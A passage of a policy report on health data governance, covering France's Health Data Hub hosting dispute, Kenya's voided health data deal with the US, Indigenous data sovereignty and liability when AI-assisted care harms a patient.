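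The protection covers only data used under a permit. Hospitals that share records by private contract may still send out copies, and an approved download of a model could include some patients' notes that the model has memorised. Inoue warns that as the EHDS develops, legal rules will need matching practical accountability for later use. The protection will also depend heavily on whether countries give their access bodies enough staff to read the logs.

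### France's Health Data Hub and its American host

The French Health Data Hub already does much of what an access body will do. Parliament created it in July 2019 as a single point of access to health data for researchers, public institutions and companies. Its history shows that a careful permit system can still fail because of who is chosen to run the computers.

In 2019 the government chose Microsoft's Azure cloud service, without a competitive tender, to host the hub. Critics objected, as Ali does about Palantir, that American suppliers are subject to US law. According to the journalist Marchandon, France's data protection regulator refused for this reason to approve a permanent transfer of the full national dataset. Microsoft's legal director later told the French Senate that the company could not block US orders for data it hosted, according to Ground News' *A credible and competitive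 European alternative exists*.

The French government promised in 2020 to stop using Microsoft for the Health Data Hub but did not do so (Guardans, 2026, *Are We Ready?*). In December 2023 the regulator accepted Microsoft's continued role, according to a parliamentary question by the deputy Lopez-Liguori (*Maintien de Microsoft au sein du Health data hub*). A law of May 2024 then required sensitive public data to be held on infrastructure protected from foreign access. By February 2026 the decree needed to implement the law was more than a year late. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, had heard a challenge to the Microsoft arrangement but had not yet ruled.

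The delay hurt researchers. The minister Clara Chappaz told the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that the national health database was not in the hub because the hub had no sufficiently secure host. The arrangement satisfied neither side because an American company still hosted the hub, which lacked its most valuable dataset.

In April 2026 the French government chose Scaleway, a subsidiary of the telecoms group Iliad, to host the Health Data Hub after comparing bidders on more than 350 technical criteria. SecNumCloud, a certification scheme run by France's cybersecurity agency, requires that non-European laws cannot give anyone access to the data. Mobile Europe's *Scaleway to replace Microsoft in hosting French Health Data Hub* suggests that Scaleway did not yet hold this certificate when it won, so the technical criteria seem to have counted for more than certification.

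Health Data Hub (2026) expects to manage its own copy of the main national database between late 2026 and early 2027, which should shorten researchers' wait for data. According to Pulse+IT's *France moving Health Data Hub to sovereign cloud provider* (2026), Scaleway will replace Azure in early 2027. France has therefore chosen a European host but, as of early December 2026, is still moving to it.

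Hospitals lag behind the hub. French authorities have put €75 million into hospitals' own data warehouses, and on 26 November the national auditor, the Cour des comptes, acknowledged progress but criticised incomplete protection from foreign control (Boero, 2026, *75 millions d'euros pour les données de santé des hôpitaux*). The government has since awarded a separate €75 million to three French cloud companies, including Scaleway, and set up a working group on moving digital health services to trusted hosts (Boero, 2026, *OVHcloud, Scaleway et Cloud Temple décrochent 75 millions d'euros*).

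The EHDS would not have prevented the French dispute. It requires access bodies to keep personal data in the EU, or in a country whose data protection the Commission recognises as adequate, but a Microsoft data centre in Paris would meet that condition. GDPR limits on transfers also apply, yet an American host that received a US order for the data would have to break either US or European law. France's certification rule is meant to avoid this conflict by excluding suppliers subject to such orders. The EHDS allows but does not require other countries to add their own conditions on foreign access. The Spanish patient's records could therefore have weaker protection from US law than a French patient's, even when the same company uses both under the same application.

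## Kenya's agreement to share health data with the United States

Kenya's government agreed to give health data to the US government as part of an aid deal worth about $2.5 billion, which the two countries signed on 4 December 2025. On 8 December 2026 Kenya's High Court declared the deal and its separate data-sharing agreement unconstitutional and void, mainly because the government had not consulted the public. The government plans to appeal.

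### Aid in return for evidence

The US Agency for International Development (USAID) ran much of America's health aid to Kenya for decades, until the Trump administration dismantled the agency in 2025. Under the new policy, the America First Global Health Strategy, the US signs agreements with individual governments, starting with Kenya. It pays these governments more directly instead of working through charities, and reduces its funding as they increase their own.

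The *Cooperation Framework* (2025) that the two governments signed shows how much Kenya's health service depended on US funding. For 2026, the US planned to pay 28,668 nurses, clinical officers and other frontline health workers, and to spend $95 million on supplies such as HIV drugs, malaria tests and mosquito nets. About 1.3 million people in Kenya take HIV treatment. Kenya was to take over most of the staff and supply costs by 2030.

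Press reports value the deal at $1.6 billion to $2.5 billion. The lower figure is the US share alone. The higher one adds $850 million that Kenya promised to spend on top of its 2025 health budget, for a total of $2.45 billion, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Court nullifies US$2.5b 'America First' health deal* (2026). Reports in Kenyan shillings range from about 208 billion to 325 billion for the same reason. The yearly amounts in the framework's appendix add up to $1.63 billion from the US, including US administrative and audit costs, and 115 billion shillings from Kenya. Kenya's share is about $890 million at the exchange rate in Cullinan's *Kenya's High Court Rules US Health MOU Is 'Unconstitutional'* (2026), so the $850 million is approximate.

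The US wanted data partly to check what its money achieved. The framework set yearly targets, such as cutting malaria deaths among young children from 3,242 in 2025 to 1,202 in 2030, and offered Kenya bonus payments for meeting some of them. American officials could ask for the information needed to audit the figures at up to 5% of health facilities. Kenya also agreed to tell the US about an outbreak within a day of detecting it. In *Kenya's Health Deal Is a Stress Test* (2026), Munga and Mosero of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, observe that this design made health data a condition of funding as well as a public health tool.

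### What data, for whom and for how long

Under a separate Data Sharing Agreement, the two governments would later draw up a list of "Covered Data Systems", stating what data each would provide, who could use it and what kind of access they would have, according to African Business' *US aid-for-data deals meet African resistance* (2026). Munga and Mosero expected the systems to include disease surveillance, electronic medical records and the software that tracks medical supplies.

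Most of the data would be aggregated into totals, such as the number of people on HIV treatment. But Kenya promised to withhold individual records only "to the maximum extent practical". People Daily's *Kenya and United States sign 7 year data sharing agreement* reports that Kenya would release identifiable information only where the programme needed it. Audits are the most likely case, because an auditor who doubts a clinic's total may want to see the patient files behind it. Under the framework, any information shared for audits had to be shared in line with Kenyan law and with the agreement of the country's data protection commissioner.

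The data agreement was to last seven years, two years longer than the aid. Ouma Oluga, the senior official in charge of medical services, said both governments needed the extra time for audits (The Standard's *Kenya to share only aggregate health data with U.S. under Sh323bn deal*).

Kenya kept ownership of the data and the intellectual property in it. Kenyan law would prevail over US law in a conflict, and the US had to report any breach by the deadlines in Kenyan law. Publications using the data needed Kenyan co-authors and official approval, according to Kenyans.co.ke's *List of Conditions U.S. Must Meet in New Health Deal with Kenya*. Ending the data agreement required written consent from both sides, which the article presents as a protection for Kenya. This rule could also have worked against Kenya, because either country could leave the aid framework with six months' notice, but Kenya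 would have needed American consent to end the data agreement.

These terms were much better for Kenya than those circulated before the signing. On 2 December 2025 the whistleblower Nelson Amenya posted what appeared to be a sample agreement on sharing specimens, and the Kenyan press reported on another draft.

| Term | Drafts before the signing | Signed agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 25 years of data for five years of funding | Seven years |
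| Governing law | US federal law | Kenyan law prevails in a conflict |
| Access | The entire national health database, according to Amenya | Data from listed systems, aggregated where practical |
| Specimens | Physical samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens | No specimen-sharing agreement |

Cullinan attributes the change to protests by Kenyan organisations, but the comparison is inexact because some of the harshest terms were in the proposed specimen agreement. Devex's *Kenya limits US access to disease outbreak data in new bilateral deal* reports that Kenya said it had not signed that agreement, but would share pathogen data on request if its regulators approved and the data related to US-supported work. The framework also allowed for a later specimen agreement.

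### A year in the courts

The Consumer Federation of Kenya (COFEK) and Okiya Omtatah, an activist who became a senator, each challenged the deal within days. On 10 December 2025 Justice Bahati Mwamuye suspended the provisions on health data before hearing the government's side (LEX Africa (2026)). The rest of the programme could go ahead.

Nine days later another High Court judge, E. C. Mwita, suspended the whole framework at Omtatah's request. In *Okoiti v Prime Cabinet Secretary* (2025), Mwita reasoned that if the government had already violated people's rights, a later ruling against the deal would be "merely academic" because nobody could reverse the violation.

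COFEK later tried to withdraw its petition. The Katiba Institute, a Kenyan group that works to uphold the constitution, objected, and in April 2026 Justice Patricia Nyaundi refused the withdrawal. She ruled that courts must keep control of petitions filed in the public interest, according to Capital Business' *Court blocks COFEK bid to withdraw US-Kenya health data case* (2026). Omtatah had said he would continue regardless.

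In October, three Court of Appeal judges set aside Mwita's order. They too were concerned about irreversible harm, but to patients, whose lives "risk being negatively and irredeemably impacted" if treatment for HIV, tuberculosis or malaria stopped (allAfrica's *Court of Appeal Clears Kenya-U.S. Health Deal for Implementation Pending Appeal* (2026)). Mwamuye's narrower order had tried to protect the data while treatment continued. This would have been hard to sustain, because Kenya had acknowledged in the framework that the programme depended on providing the data the US requested for reporting.

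The Court of Appeal had decided only whether the deal could proceed in the meantime. Nyaundi ruled on the deal's legality on 8 December, eight weeks after the appeal decision.

### What the High Court decided

Nyaundi declared both agreements void with immediate effect. According to most accounts of the judgment, the main ground was that the government breached Article 10 of the constitution in how it made the agreements. According to KELIN (2026), a Kenyan health rights group, it breached the article's requirements of public participation, transparency and accountability.

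The government argued that the framework was non-binding, and the document's text states that it "does not give rise to rights or obligations". Omtatah argued that it was in substance a treaty and needed Parliament's approval. Nyaundi found that it was a binding agreement but not a treaty. She held that the government still needed meaningful public participation before committing Kenyans to it, so ministers can't avoid consulting the public by calling such a deal a framework.

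Other reports give weak data protection as a ground for the ruling, either instead of the lack of public participation or in addition to it. allAfrica's *Govt to Appeal Ruling Declaring $2.5 Billion U.S. Health Deal Unconstitutional* (2026) does not mention public participation. It reports that Nyaundi found the government had not met constitutional requirements, particularly on the safeguards needed before it could share health data with a foreign government, and noted that the agreement allowed the government to share personal information in some circumstances. The Associated Press story in the Jamaica Gleaner reports both the failure to consult the public and a separate ruling that the data agreement violated the constitution. KELIN and Cullinan mention only Article 10.

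The difference affects what the government can do next. If only the process was at fault, it could consult the public and sign the same text again. If the safeguards were also inadequate, it would have to renegotiate them with the US. The process ground is the firmer explanation for why both agreements fell, since it applies to both the money for mosquito nets and the data.

The attorney general and the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner asked Nyaundi for a 30-day suspension of the ruling that the deal was unconstitutional, and she refused. The commissioner's request is awkward for the government's case because the government had presented that office as one of the bodies that would approve each transfer and protect patients.

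Health minister Aden Duale said the government would obey the ruling while it appealed, and that treatment would continue. The ruling could still be costly, because the framework provided for $388 million of American support in the US financial year that began in October 2026.

### Control after the data leaves Kenya

The government's strongest argument was that refusing the money could cost lives. It told Mwita that the abrupt withdrawal of American funding in 2025 had threatened Kenya's medicines, health workers and data systems, with potentially catastrophic results. It also argued that older American aid had bypassed the government's budget, so officials could not properly track the spending. The framework would have put that money under Kenyan management and moved American-run data systems to Kenya's Digital Health Agency. In this respect it would have given Kenya more control over its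 health data.

Officials also denied that they were giving up anything new. Susan Burns, the senior US diplomat in Nairobi, said the two countries already had data agreements and were putting similar policies in writing (The Standard's *Suspect health deal*). The government's lawyer told Mwita that Kenyan law would still apply, so the petitioners should wait to see how the deal worked in practice.

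COFEK replied that Kenyan courts and regulators would have no power to recall data, restrict it or oversee its use once it was abroad, according to Xinhua's *Kenyan court nullifies U.S. health funding deal* (2026). Petitioners also feared that American pharmaceutical laboratories would use the data (The Citizen's *Court declares US-Kenya health deal unconstitutional* (2026)). COFEK's objection applies even to a well-written agreement, because a clause giving Kenyan law priority still has to be enforced against a foreign government.

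Worldcoin, a digital identity project linked to OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, collected biometric data from about 300,000 Kenyans, and in 2025 a Kenyan court ordered it to delete the data. A court could not easily give the US government the same order, because under the framework the US kept its diplomatic immunities and the two governments would settle any disagreement through diplomatic talks. A patient whose HIV status leaked in Washington would have had to rely on Kenya's foreign ministry to raise the matter.

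*Health Data Protection and Governance under the Kenya–US Health Agreement*, an article in a human rights journal, describes Kenya's position as "data ownership without control". Ownership would have given Kenya grounds to object to misuse, but Kenya would first have had to discover it, and then object to a government that was paying thousands of Kenya's health workers.

### What the agreements left open about AI

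Most of the AI in the framework would have run inside Kenya's health service. The two governments planned to add clinical decision support based on machine learning to TaifaCare, the record software already installed in 1,500 public facilities. They also planned to use AI to detect outbreaks and forecast demand for medical supplies. The US set aside $175 million for data systems as a whole. The framework does not name a developer for these tools or assign responsibility for errors in their output.

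The larger dispute is over what the US could do with the data it received. Munga and Mosero warn that American agencies might share it with companies or add it to datasets used to train AI models, because the text neither authorises nor forbids such reuse. They are right that there were no binding limits, but there were non-binding ones. Under the framework, neither government was "expected" to use the other's information for a new purpose, or pass it to anyone except its own contractors, without written consent. Disclosures required by law were exempt. The data agreement also tied the data to the aid programme. Kenya could have cited these clauses if it learned that an American company was training a model on its data, but it would have had trouble enforcing them.

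A generative model like Foresight learns from the order of events in each patient's life, which a table of monthly totals doesn't contain. Aggregated Kenyan data would be useful for forecasting outbreaks or drug demand, but much less useful for predicting one patient's illness. The data would be far more valuable for training if American officials obtained individual records under the exception to aggregation.

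Aggregation doesn't fully protect patients either. If a small clinic reports one new HIV diagnosis among pregnant women in a month, a neighbour who knows who visited may guess who she is. Munga and Mosero note that linking a large health dataset with other data can often re-identify people. Shirley Genga, a human rights researcher, argues in JURIST's *Kenya’s Health Data Deal With the US* (2026) that the agreement relied on aggregation without acknowledging that AI can re-identify individuals. She adds that an AI system can keep what it has learned after its developer loses access to the data. The seven-year limit would therefore have ended the flow of data but not the use of models trained on it. Genga concedes that the agreement's ordinary privacy protections were arguably adequate, and that Kenyan organisations using AI pose the same risks.

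It is unclear what Kenya would have gained if its data had contributed to a profitable product. The framework left rights over jointly developed products to case-by-case decisions. A model that an American company developed alone would probably fall outside that clause, and owning the original data would not necessarily make Kenya an owner of the model. Munga and Mosero contrast the framework with the World Health Organization's planned system for sharing pathogens, which Kenya supported and which includes rules for sharing the resulting benefits with countries that supply samples and genetic data. They expect a country that urgently needs aid to be in a weak position when it negotiates benefits later.

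This objection is stronger for genetic sequences and patient records, which companies can use to develop vaccines, tests and software, than for the programme totals that the US needed to check its spending. A clearer agreement could have allowed the totals for audits and required a new contract, with a share of the benefits, for anything else.

### Health data as a strategic asset

Kenya's Digital Health Act of 2023 defines health data as a strategic national asset. It requires organisations to store the data in Kenya and allows transfers abroad only in limited cases, such as when a patient travels for treatment. Munga and Mosero conclude that the routine transfers planned under the agreement appear to fall outside those cases. The government disagreed, and Duale defended the deal by calling health data "a national strategic asset" that his ministry would protect (allAfrica's *Govt Assures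 Public On Data Privacy in New USD1.6bn Health Deal*). Nyaundi reportedly also called the data a strategic asset, but concluded that the government could not share it without constitutional safeguards and public oversight.

Calling data a national asset asserts a claim against foreigners but doesn't settle who within the country decides, so a government may use the idea to protect data or to trade it for aid. Nyaundi's ruling makes the government answer to the public before it trades data, which gives patients a say only as members of that public. Omtatah had also argued that nobody could share a person's medical data without that person's permission, but the reported grounds for the ruling don't establish such a right. A national consultation would also not necessarily satisfy communities that want to control their own data.

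### Other African governments

By March 2026, 22 African countries had signed health agreements under the US strategy, according to Munga and Mosero. Nigeria, Rwanda and Uganda are among them. Zimbabwe rejected its proposed deal because of concerns over data sharing. Zambia objected to the data clauses and other terms while it was still negotiating. allAfrica's *Kenyan Court Voids $2.45 Billion U.S. Health Deal* (2026) reports that governments that resisted were also concerned about access to biological resources.

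Zimbabwe and Zambia objected before committing, when they could still refuse or ask for better terms. Kenya's government improved the terms before signing, but the remaining objections went to court after officials had begun planning around the money. A government that objects early avoids that disruption, though its patients may still lose the aid.

Nyaundi's ruling does not bind courts in the other countries. Semafor's *Kenya pushes back as US eyes more African health deals* predicted that leaders in countries with weaker data protection laws would face little effective opposition. A law alone may not make opposition effective, though. Genga counts 44 African countries with comprehensive data protection laws, twice the number that had signed agreements by March. Besides its law, Kenya had petitioners willing to sue within a week and a judge who refused to let the case end when one of them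 tried to withdraw.

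## Indigenous and collective control of health data

In 1989 a member of the Havasupai Tribe in Arizona asked an anthropologist to investigate why so many of its people had diabetes. Researchers from Arizona State University (ASU) took blood samples, then also used them for studies unrelated to the disease. The Tribe complained of harm to its people as a whole, which consent forms and the removal of names are not designed to prevent. Indigenous organisations in Canada, New Zealand and elsewhere have written rules that would give the group itself a say in how its data are used, and some health bodies have begun to apply them.

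### From diabetes to ancient migration

The anthropologist, John Martin, brought in an ASU geneticist, Therese Markow, who also wanted to study schizophrenia. Martin told her that the Havasupai would probably not be interested. She applied for a schizophrenia grant almost immediately, according to the Arizona Court of Appeals in *Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008). *Indigenous Peoples' human genomic sovereignty* recounts that the tribal council had authorised research only into a genetic link with diabetes. By 1992 the team had taken blood from more than 200 people, according to the court, though other accounts range from about 100 to 400. Markow reported in 1991 that tribe members' genes varied too little to explain who got diabetes.

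Researchers at ASU and elsewhere continued to use the samples for at least four doctoral dissertations and various papers. Some dealt with schizophrenia and inbreeding, and others with the theory that the ancestors of Native Americans migrated from Asia. The Havasupai believe they originated in the Grand Canyon. That belief is the basis of their sovereignty and their claim to be the canyon's guardians, according to The Independent's *Blood feud in the Grand Canyon*.

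Carletta Tilousi, a member of the Tribe, attended a student's dissertation defence in March 2003 and asked how he had obtained the donors' permission, but got no clear answer. Two months later the Tribe banished ASU and its staff from the reservation. The Tribe and 52 of its members then sued separately, and the Tribe offered to settle for $50 million. A trial court dismissed both cases because the letters announcing the claims did not justify the sums demanded, but the appeal court revived them in November 2008.

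The Arizona Board of Regents, which governs the state's public universities, settled with the Havasupai Tribe in April 2010. It apologised, returned the blood samples and paid $700,000 to 41 tribal members. It also offered scholarships and agreed to help seek outside funding for a clinic and a high school, according to their joint statement (Havasupai Tribe and Arizona Board of Regents, 2010).

### What consent and de-identification missed

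The consent form said the samples would be used to "study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders". According to Stanford Law School's *The Havasupai Case and How to Make Consent Forms Better*, that wording would permit the later studies. But a form is only evidence of what people agreed to, and the donors had understood that the research was about diabetes. The wording also fits research on schizophrenia much better than research on ancient migration. Markow said the settlement did not condemn the researchers, and noted that a federal judge had dismissed several claims, including lack of informed consent. Because the parties settled, no court decided what the donors had agreed to, and Mello and Wolf (2010), in *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case*, observe that the settlement left a difficult question open for genetic research.

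The Stanford article recommends letting each donor choose between any research, diabetes research only, and nothing beyond the current study. That choice would have prevented the surprise, but only part of the harm. The Tribe has about 650 members. Even if every donor had ticked "any research", a paper on inbreeding among the Havasupai would still have described hundreds of people who never gave blood.

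Removing the donors' names would not have helped either, because the Tribe's name was the damaging detail. US research rules generally exempt samples that researchers can't link to identifiable people. But *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data* explains that stigma and other "group harm" can follow when a collection keeps the group's name. HIPAA's safe harbor list of identifiers to remove does not include Tribal membership, so a hospital could generally release de-identified records that still name a patient's Tribe.

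Generative AI could make this kind of harm easier to cause. A researcher once needed samples and a laboratory to make a claim about a community. Anyone with access to a model trained on labelled records could ask it which community has the most alcohol dependence. The answer would identify no patient, but it could affect how an employer or insurer treats everyone in that community.

The law gives groups little protection. The Tribe tried to sue as a government protecting its people, but a federal court dismissed that part of the claim. In Europe, the GDPR protects individuals well but offers "limited safeguards for collective rights", according to *Collective interests, health research ethics and data governance for Indigenous Sámi populations* (Siri and Axelsson, 2026).

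Some institutions have partly closed the gap with their own rules. The University of Arizona's *Research Involving Native Americans or International Indigenous Populations* (2026) requires researchers to submit proof of a Tribe's approval if a study may foreseeably lead to generalisations about that Tribe. This rule would have covered the migration research, but it binds only people who need the university's ethics approval, which a technology company buying de-identified records normally doesn't.

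### OCAP, CARE and Māori data sovereignty

Canada's First Nations set out the best-known principles, OCAP (ownership, control, access and possession), in 1998 while planning a health survey. The First Nations Information Governance Centre explains in *The First Nations Principles of OCAP®* that OCAP exists largely because Western law does not recognise a community's rights in its information. The Centre also lists the Havasupai study among the motives, although the misuse in that study came to light five years after First Nations adopted OCAP.

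| Principle | What it asserts | What it would mean for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | A community owns its information collectively, as a person owns personal information | Ask the First Nation, as well as the patients and the hospital |
| Control | The Nation may direct every stage of research | Let it help choose the model's purpose and review the results |
| Access | The Nation can obtain data about itself, wherever someone holds it | Return data and findings in a usable form |
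| Possession | Physical control of the data, which makes ownership enforceable | Train on computers that the Nation controls, or that a steward runs for it |

Possession matters because a body that holds data can refuse requests for it, while an owner without possession has to ask for it. The Sioux Lookout First Nations Health Authority is the data steward for 33 First Nations in northern Ontario. In May 2026 its policy analyst, Steffanie Petroni, spoke about the harm done when access to data is delayed or denied (Laskaris, 2026, *Data access delayed or denied has serious implications for First Nations*).

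OCAP applies only to First Nations, and each Nation may interpret it differently. The CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) apply to Indigenous data anywhere. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, published them in 2019 to complement the FAIR principles for open science. Under FAIR, data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable, but it doesn't have to benefit the people it describes.

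Under CARE, anyone using the data should be able to show how the people it describes benefit and who among them approved the use. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025) calls the principles a minimum standard and gives priority to a community's own rules where they exist. It also applies CARE to data that institutions have already collected. On that view, a hospital could not justify training a model on old records merely by pointing out that it gathered them before 2019.

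Māori data sovereignty starts from the idea that data about Māori people is a taonga, or treasure. In *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026), the technologist Amber Craig says such data has whakapapa (genealogy) and tapu (sacredness), and that people should be its stewards, not its owners. The Māori network Te Mana Raraunga turned the idea into principles in 2018, including storing the data in New Zealand whenever possible.

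In October 2025 Te Kāhui Raraunga, which works for a group of iwi (tribal) leaders, released a non-binding framework for AI. It asks public agencies to monitor systems for bias, state who is accountable, and be able to stop using or change a system that proves prejudiced. It also recommends an independent monitoring body and a public register of algorithms, according to RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data* (2025).

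### New Zealand's review of AI scribes

Anyone planning to develop or introduce AI at Health New Zealand, the national health service, must register the plan with a national expert group, which assesses matters including safety, law, bias and "Māori health and Māori data sovereignty". The group's members include two staff from the service's Māori health team. According to Health New Zealand's *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithm Expert Advisory Group*, the group can endorse a project and recommend conditions, but other bodies, such as those responsible for privacy or data governance, make the final decision. Agreement by half the members present counts as consensus, so the two Māori health staff have no veto.

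Health New Zealand built its own AI scribe, Tuhi, which went into use in September 2024. Its *Use of AI driven Clinical Documentation* explains that staff had found that some foreign companies' terms suggested they would train models on New Zealanders' data. Staff also doubted that those companies would ever adapt their products to local accents and the Māori words in everyday speech.

In April 2025 the health minister, Simeon Brown, asked for commercial scribes to be endorsed. The group's chair, Robyn Whittaker, and a colleague replied in a briefing, *Ambient Scribes*, that suppliers must be prohibited from training AI on local clinical data without a formal agreement and strict controls (Whittaker and Hopley, 2025). By 20 July two products, Heidi and iMedX, had passed the privacy, security and expert group reviews (McBeth, 2025, *Two AI medical scribes endorsed by Health NZ*).

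The group endorsed only the paid version of Heidi, and the health service forbids staff from entering patient information into any unapproved tool. Health New Zealand's *Generative AI and Large Language Models* warns that public models usually keep what people type and are unlikely to respect Māori data sovereignty. The guidance names the products the group endorsed but not any it rejected, so outsiders can't tell whether Māori objections have ever stopped one.

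The data still left New Zealand after the review. In May 2026, ten months after the endorsement, Health New Zealand (2026) told a member of the public that Heidi's model was hosted in Sydney. The company had promised to move it to New Zealand once the infrastructure was available. The person had quoted an assessment whose reviewers could not confirm the model's location. Health New Zealand also refused, on commercial grounds, to release its cybersecurity register of AI systems.

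The group changed the terms on which clinicians use AI, but its authority is administrative. Whittaker said in June 2026 that New Zealand has no specific law on AI in healthcare, according to the University of Auckland's *AI in Health* (2026). A minister or a later board could therefore drop the Māori data sovereignty test without Parliament's approval.

### Genome Canada and the chiefs

In Canada, pressure from First Nations changed the handling of a national genetic database before it was complete. Genome Canada, a research funder, plans to collect more than 100,000 genomes over four years. In September 2025 the Assembly of First Nations, which represents First Nations' chiefs, passed a resolution raising concerns about how the project would govern genetic data. Genome Canada's *AFN resolution on genomic data sovereignty* supports the resolution's aims and says that data from Indigenous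 participants will stay with the individual research projects until formal arrangements exist. The Assembly had no power to order this, but Genome Canada had publicly committed to OCAP and could not easily ignore the resolution.

Genome Canada's *Data from Indigenous Peoples in the Canadian Precision Health Initiative* describes four choices for Indigenous participants. They can leave their data with the local project, add it to the national library, add it to a separate library under Indigenous governance, or add it to both libraries. The national library removes any sign that the person is Indigenous, while the separate library keeps that information because doctors need Indigenous reference data to tell whether a patient's unusual gene variant is harmful or merely common in that population.

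Removing a group's label from data protects the group from hostile comparisons but removes most of the benefit to it. The protection is only partial for genomes, because DNA carries information about ancestry. Genome Canada admits that it settled much of its data governance project by project before it had an overall framework, and says it is correcting this.

### Data trusts and cooperatives

Patients who share an illness or a town, but have no government of their own, could act together through a data trust. In a data trust, people authorise trustees to manage their data, or their legal rights over it, and the trustees must act in their interests. A trustee could refuse a company's request, negotiate conditions for thousands of patients at once, and go to court if the company broke them. An English pilot, the General Practice Data Trust, explored the idea with patients who had opted out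 of sharing their GP records. Some of them might be willing to share their records with a body they trusted more than the government.

In a data cooperative, the patients are the owners. MIDATA, a Swiss non-profit founded in 2015, lets anyone open an account and store health data. Researchers propose projects, an ethics committee reviews them, and each account holder decides whether to take part. One project used an app to collect pollen allergy symptoms. Account holders who buy a share become members, with one vote each on how the cooperative is run. Switzerland has about nine million people, but MIDATA has only thousands of users and far fewer voting members.

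Health data cooperatives stay small partly because a patient gains little from joining. Any benefit comes years later and also reaches people who didn't join. Recruiting members costs money, and a non-profit that refuses to sell data has trouble raising it. Researchers also have larger sources of data. A cooperative with 20,000 members would have about ten people with a disease that affects five in 10,000, whereas an access body under the European Health Data Space could supply the records of everyone in the country who has not opted out.

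The law also limits collective control. The EU's Data Governance Act of 2022 recognises data cooperatives, but treats GDPR rights as personal rights that people can't sign away. A cooperative can advise its members and negotiate for them, but can't permanently take over their right to object or withdraw consent.

### Who speaks for the group

Unlike members of a cooperative, who choose to join, people are usually born into a Nation, and they may disagree with its leaders. The Havasupai council approved the diabetes study, and the members who later sued had their own lawyers. A cautious council might block research that a sick member wants, or one short of money might sell access that members would have refused.

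Tribes in the United States can regulate research on their own land, but it is often unclear who should approve a study of their citizens in a city. *A workshop considering genetic research and data collection* (Spicer, 2026) reports on a three-day meeting where 36 experts discussed this. They saw solidarity as a reason for Tribes to review research on their people wherever they live, and suggested changes that Tribes, universities and the national government could make. There are more than 570 federally recognised Tribes, so a study in one large city could need permission from dozens of them, and researchers might respond by leaving Native patients out.

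Elected councils are imperfect representatives, but so are the hospital boards and ministers who make these decisions now, and a Nation's citizens can at least vote its council out. It also helps to separate decisions about a person's own care from decisions about data on the whole nation. If the woman with diabetes belonged to an Indigenous nation, she could still show her record to any doctor or chatbot she liked. But if a developer wanted a dataset labelled with her nation's name, the findings would describe everyone in the nation, and her consent would be a poor substitute for theirs. Her genome is still the hardest case, because it also describes her relatives. In its policy manual, the US National Institutes of Health asks its researchers to respect Tribal sovereignty while "recognizing the autonomy of individuals who choose to enroll", but it doesn't rank the two.

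### Gaps in the training data

Indigenous people make up less than 0.05% of participants in genetic research worldwide, according to *Perspectives on Genetic Research*, a study of Navajo opinion. A model trained on data from so few Indigenous people is more likely to misjudge their health risks, and each refusal to share data widens the gap. The Navajo Nation, for example, declared a moratorium on genetic research in 2002.

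Supporters of Indigenous control reply that distrust caused much of the gap. Lawyers for the Havasupai plaintiffs wrote that many of their clients had become afraid to visit the clinic or give blood for their own treatment. Control over later uses could produce more data than open access does if it persuades people to take part. The Indigenous-governed library in Canada is a test of that idea, but there is not yet evidence that it works. Kirikowhai Mikaere of Te Kāhui Raraunga says that Māori data sovereignty is "really not about restriction".

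Even with full participation, a nation of 650 people would not have enough records to train its own model, but it could test one. Using a few hundred records kept on its own computers, the nation could check whether a developer's diabetes model makes large errors for its members, without having to show the developer the records. The council could then refuse the product or ask for changes, provided the clinic had agreed not to use it without the council's approval.

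Better data would also leave other problems unsolved. *Co-Defining Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Priorities for First Nations People* (Lovo, 2026) describes a meeting in Winnipeg where about 70 people from First Nations communities and from disability and health organisations discussed AI and digital health. They wanted each Nation to govern its own data, and AI to support human carers without replacing them. They also talked about transport, a lack of devices, and places with no phone signal, where even an accurate model would be no use.

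## When AI-assisted care harms a patient: court decisions and jury experiments

US courts have decided very few cases about patients injured by medical AI, so it is unclear who would have to pay. Under existing rules, the doctor is usually the easiest party to sue. Experiments with invented malpractice cases have found that mock jurors can be less sympathetic to a doctor who rejects an AI's correct output. Doctors who follow an incorrect output also face legal risk. The American Medical Association (AMA) wants legislators to move liability towards developers and hospitals.

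### A wrong dose in a summary

Suppose the woman with type 2 diabetes goes into a US hospital with pneumonia. Her record runs to hundreds of pages, and the hospital's tool, built on a language model, condenses it to one page for the admitting doctor. The record correctly lists fourteen units of long-acting insulin a night, but the summary gives forty. Many people with type 2 diabetes take forty units, so the figure doesn't look wrong. The doctor orders it and a nurse injects it. Overnight, her blood sugar drops so low that she has a seizure and suffers permanent brain damage.

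The patient sues the doctor, the hospital and the developer. To prove negligence, she must show that a defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to meet it, and so caused her injury.

### The doctor

A doctor has to meet the standard of care, which is roughly what a competent doctor in the same specialty would have done with the same resources. The patient's expert witness would testify that competent doctors check an insulin dose against the medication list, because a mistake can kill and the check takes a minute. The doctor's expert might reply that doctors have always relied on summaries by colleagues, and that the hospital supplied this one to save them from reading hundreds of pages. The patient has the better argument, since the correct dose was in the record.

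The standard of care could shift as more doctors use AI. In a 2026 AMA survey, 81% of physicians reported using AI at work, about twice the 2023 level, according to JUCM, an urgent care journal. If most doctors came to accept summaries unchecked, this doctor could defend doing so as normal practice, but that defence is becoming weaker. Medical Economics (2025) describes a new restatement of malpractice law, a legal summary that judges often consult, which relies less on custom and more on what is reasonable. A court that followed it could find a doctor negligent for taking a shortcut even if the shortcut was common.

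A doctor who ignored the tool and read the record would be fairly safe from liability today, because malpractice law generally protects accepted minority practices, even old-fashioned ones. That may change too. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* describes an emerging argument that doctors could be negligent for not using a highly accurate tool that would have prevented an error.

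### The hospital

Under vicarious liability, a hospital is liable for its employees' negligence at work. Many US hospital doctors, however, are independent contractors. To hold the hospital liable for a contractor's negligence, a patient would have to show that the hospital presented the doctor as its own and, in some states, that the patient relied on this.

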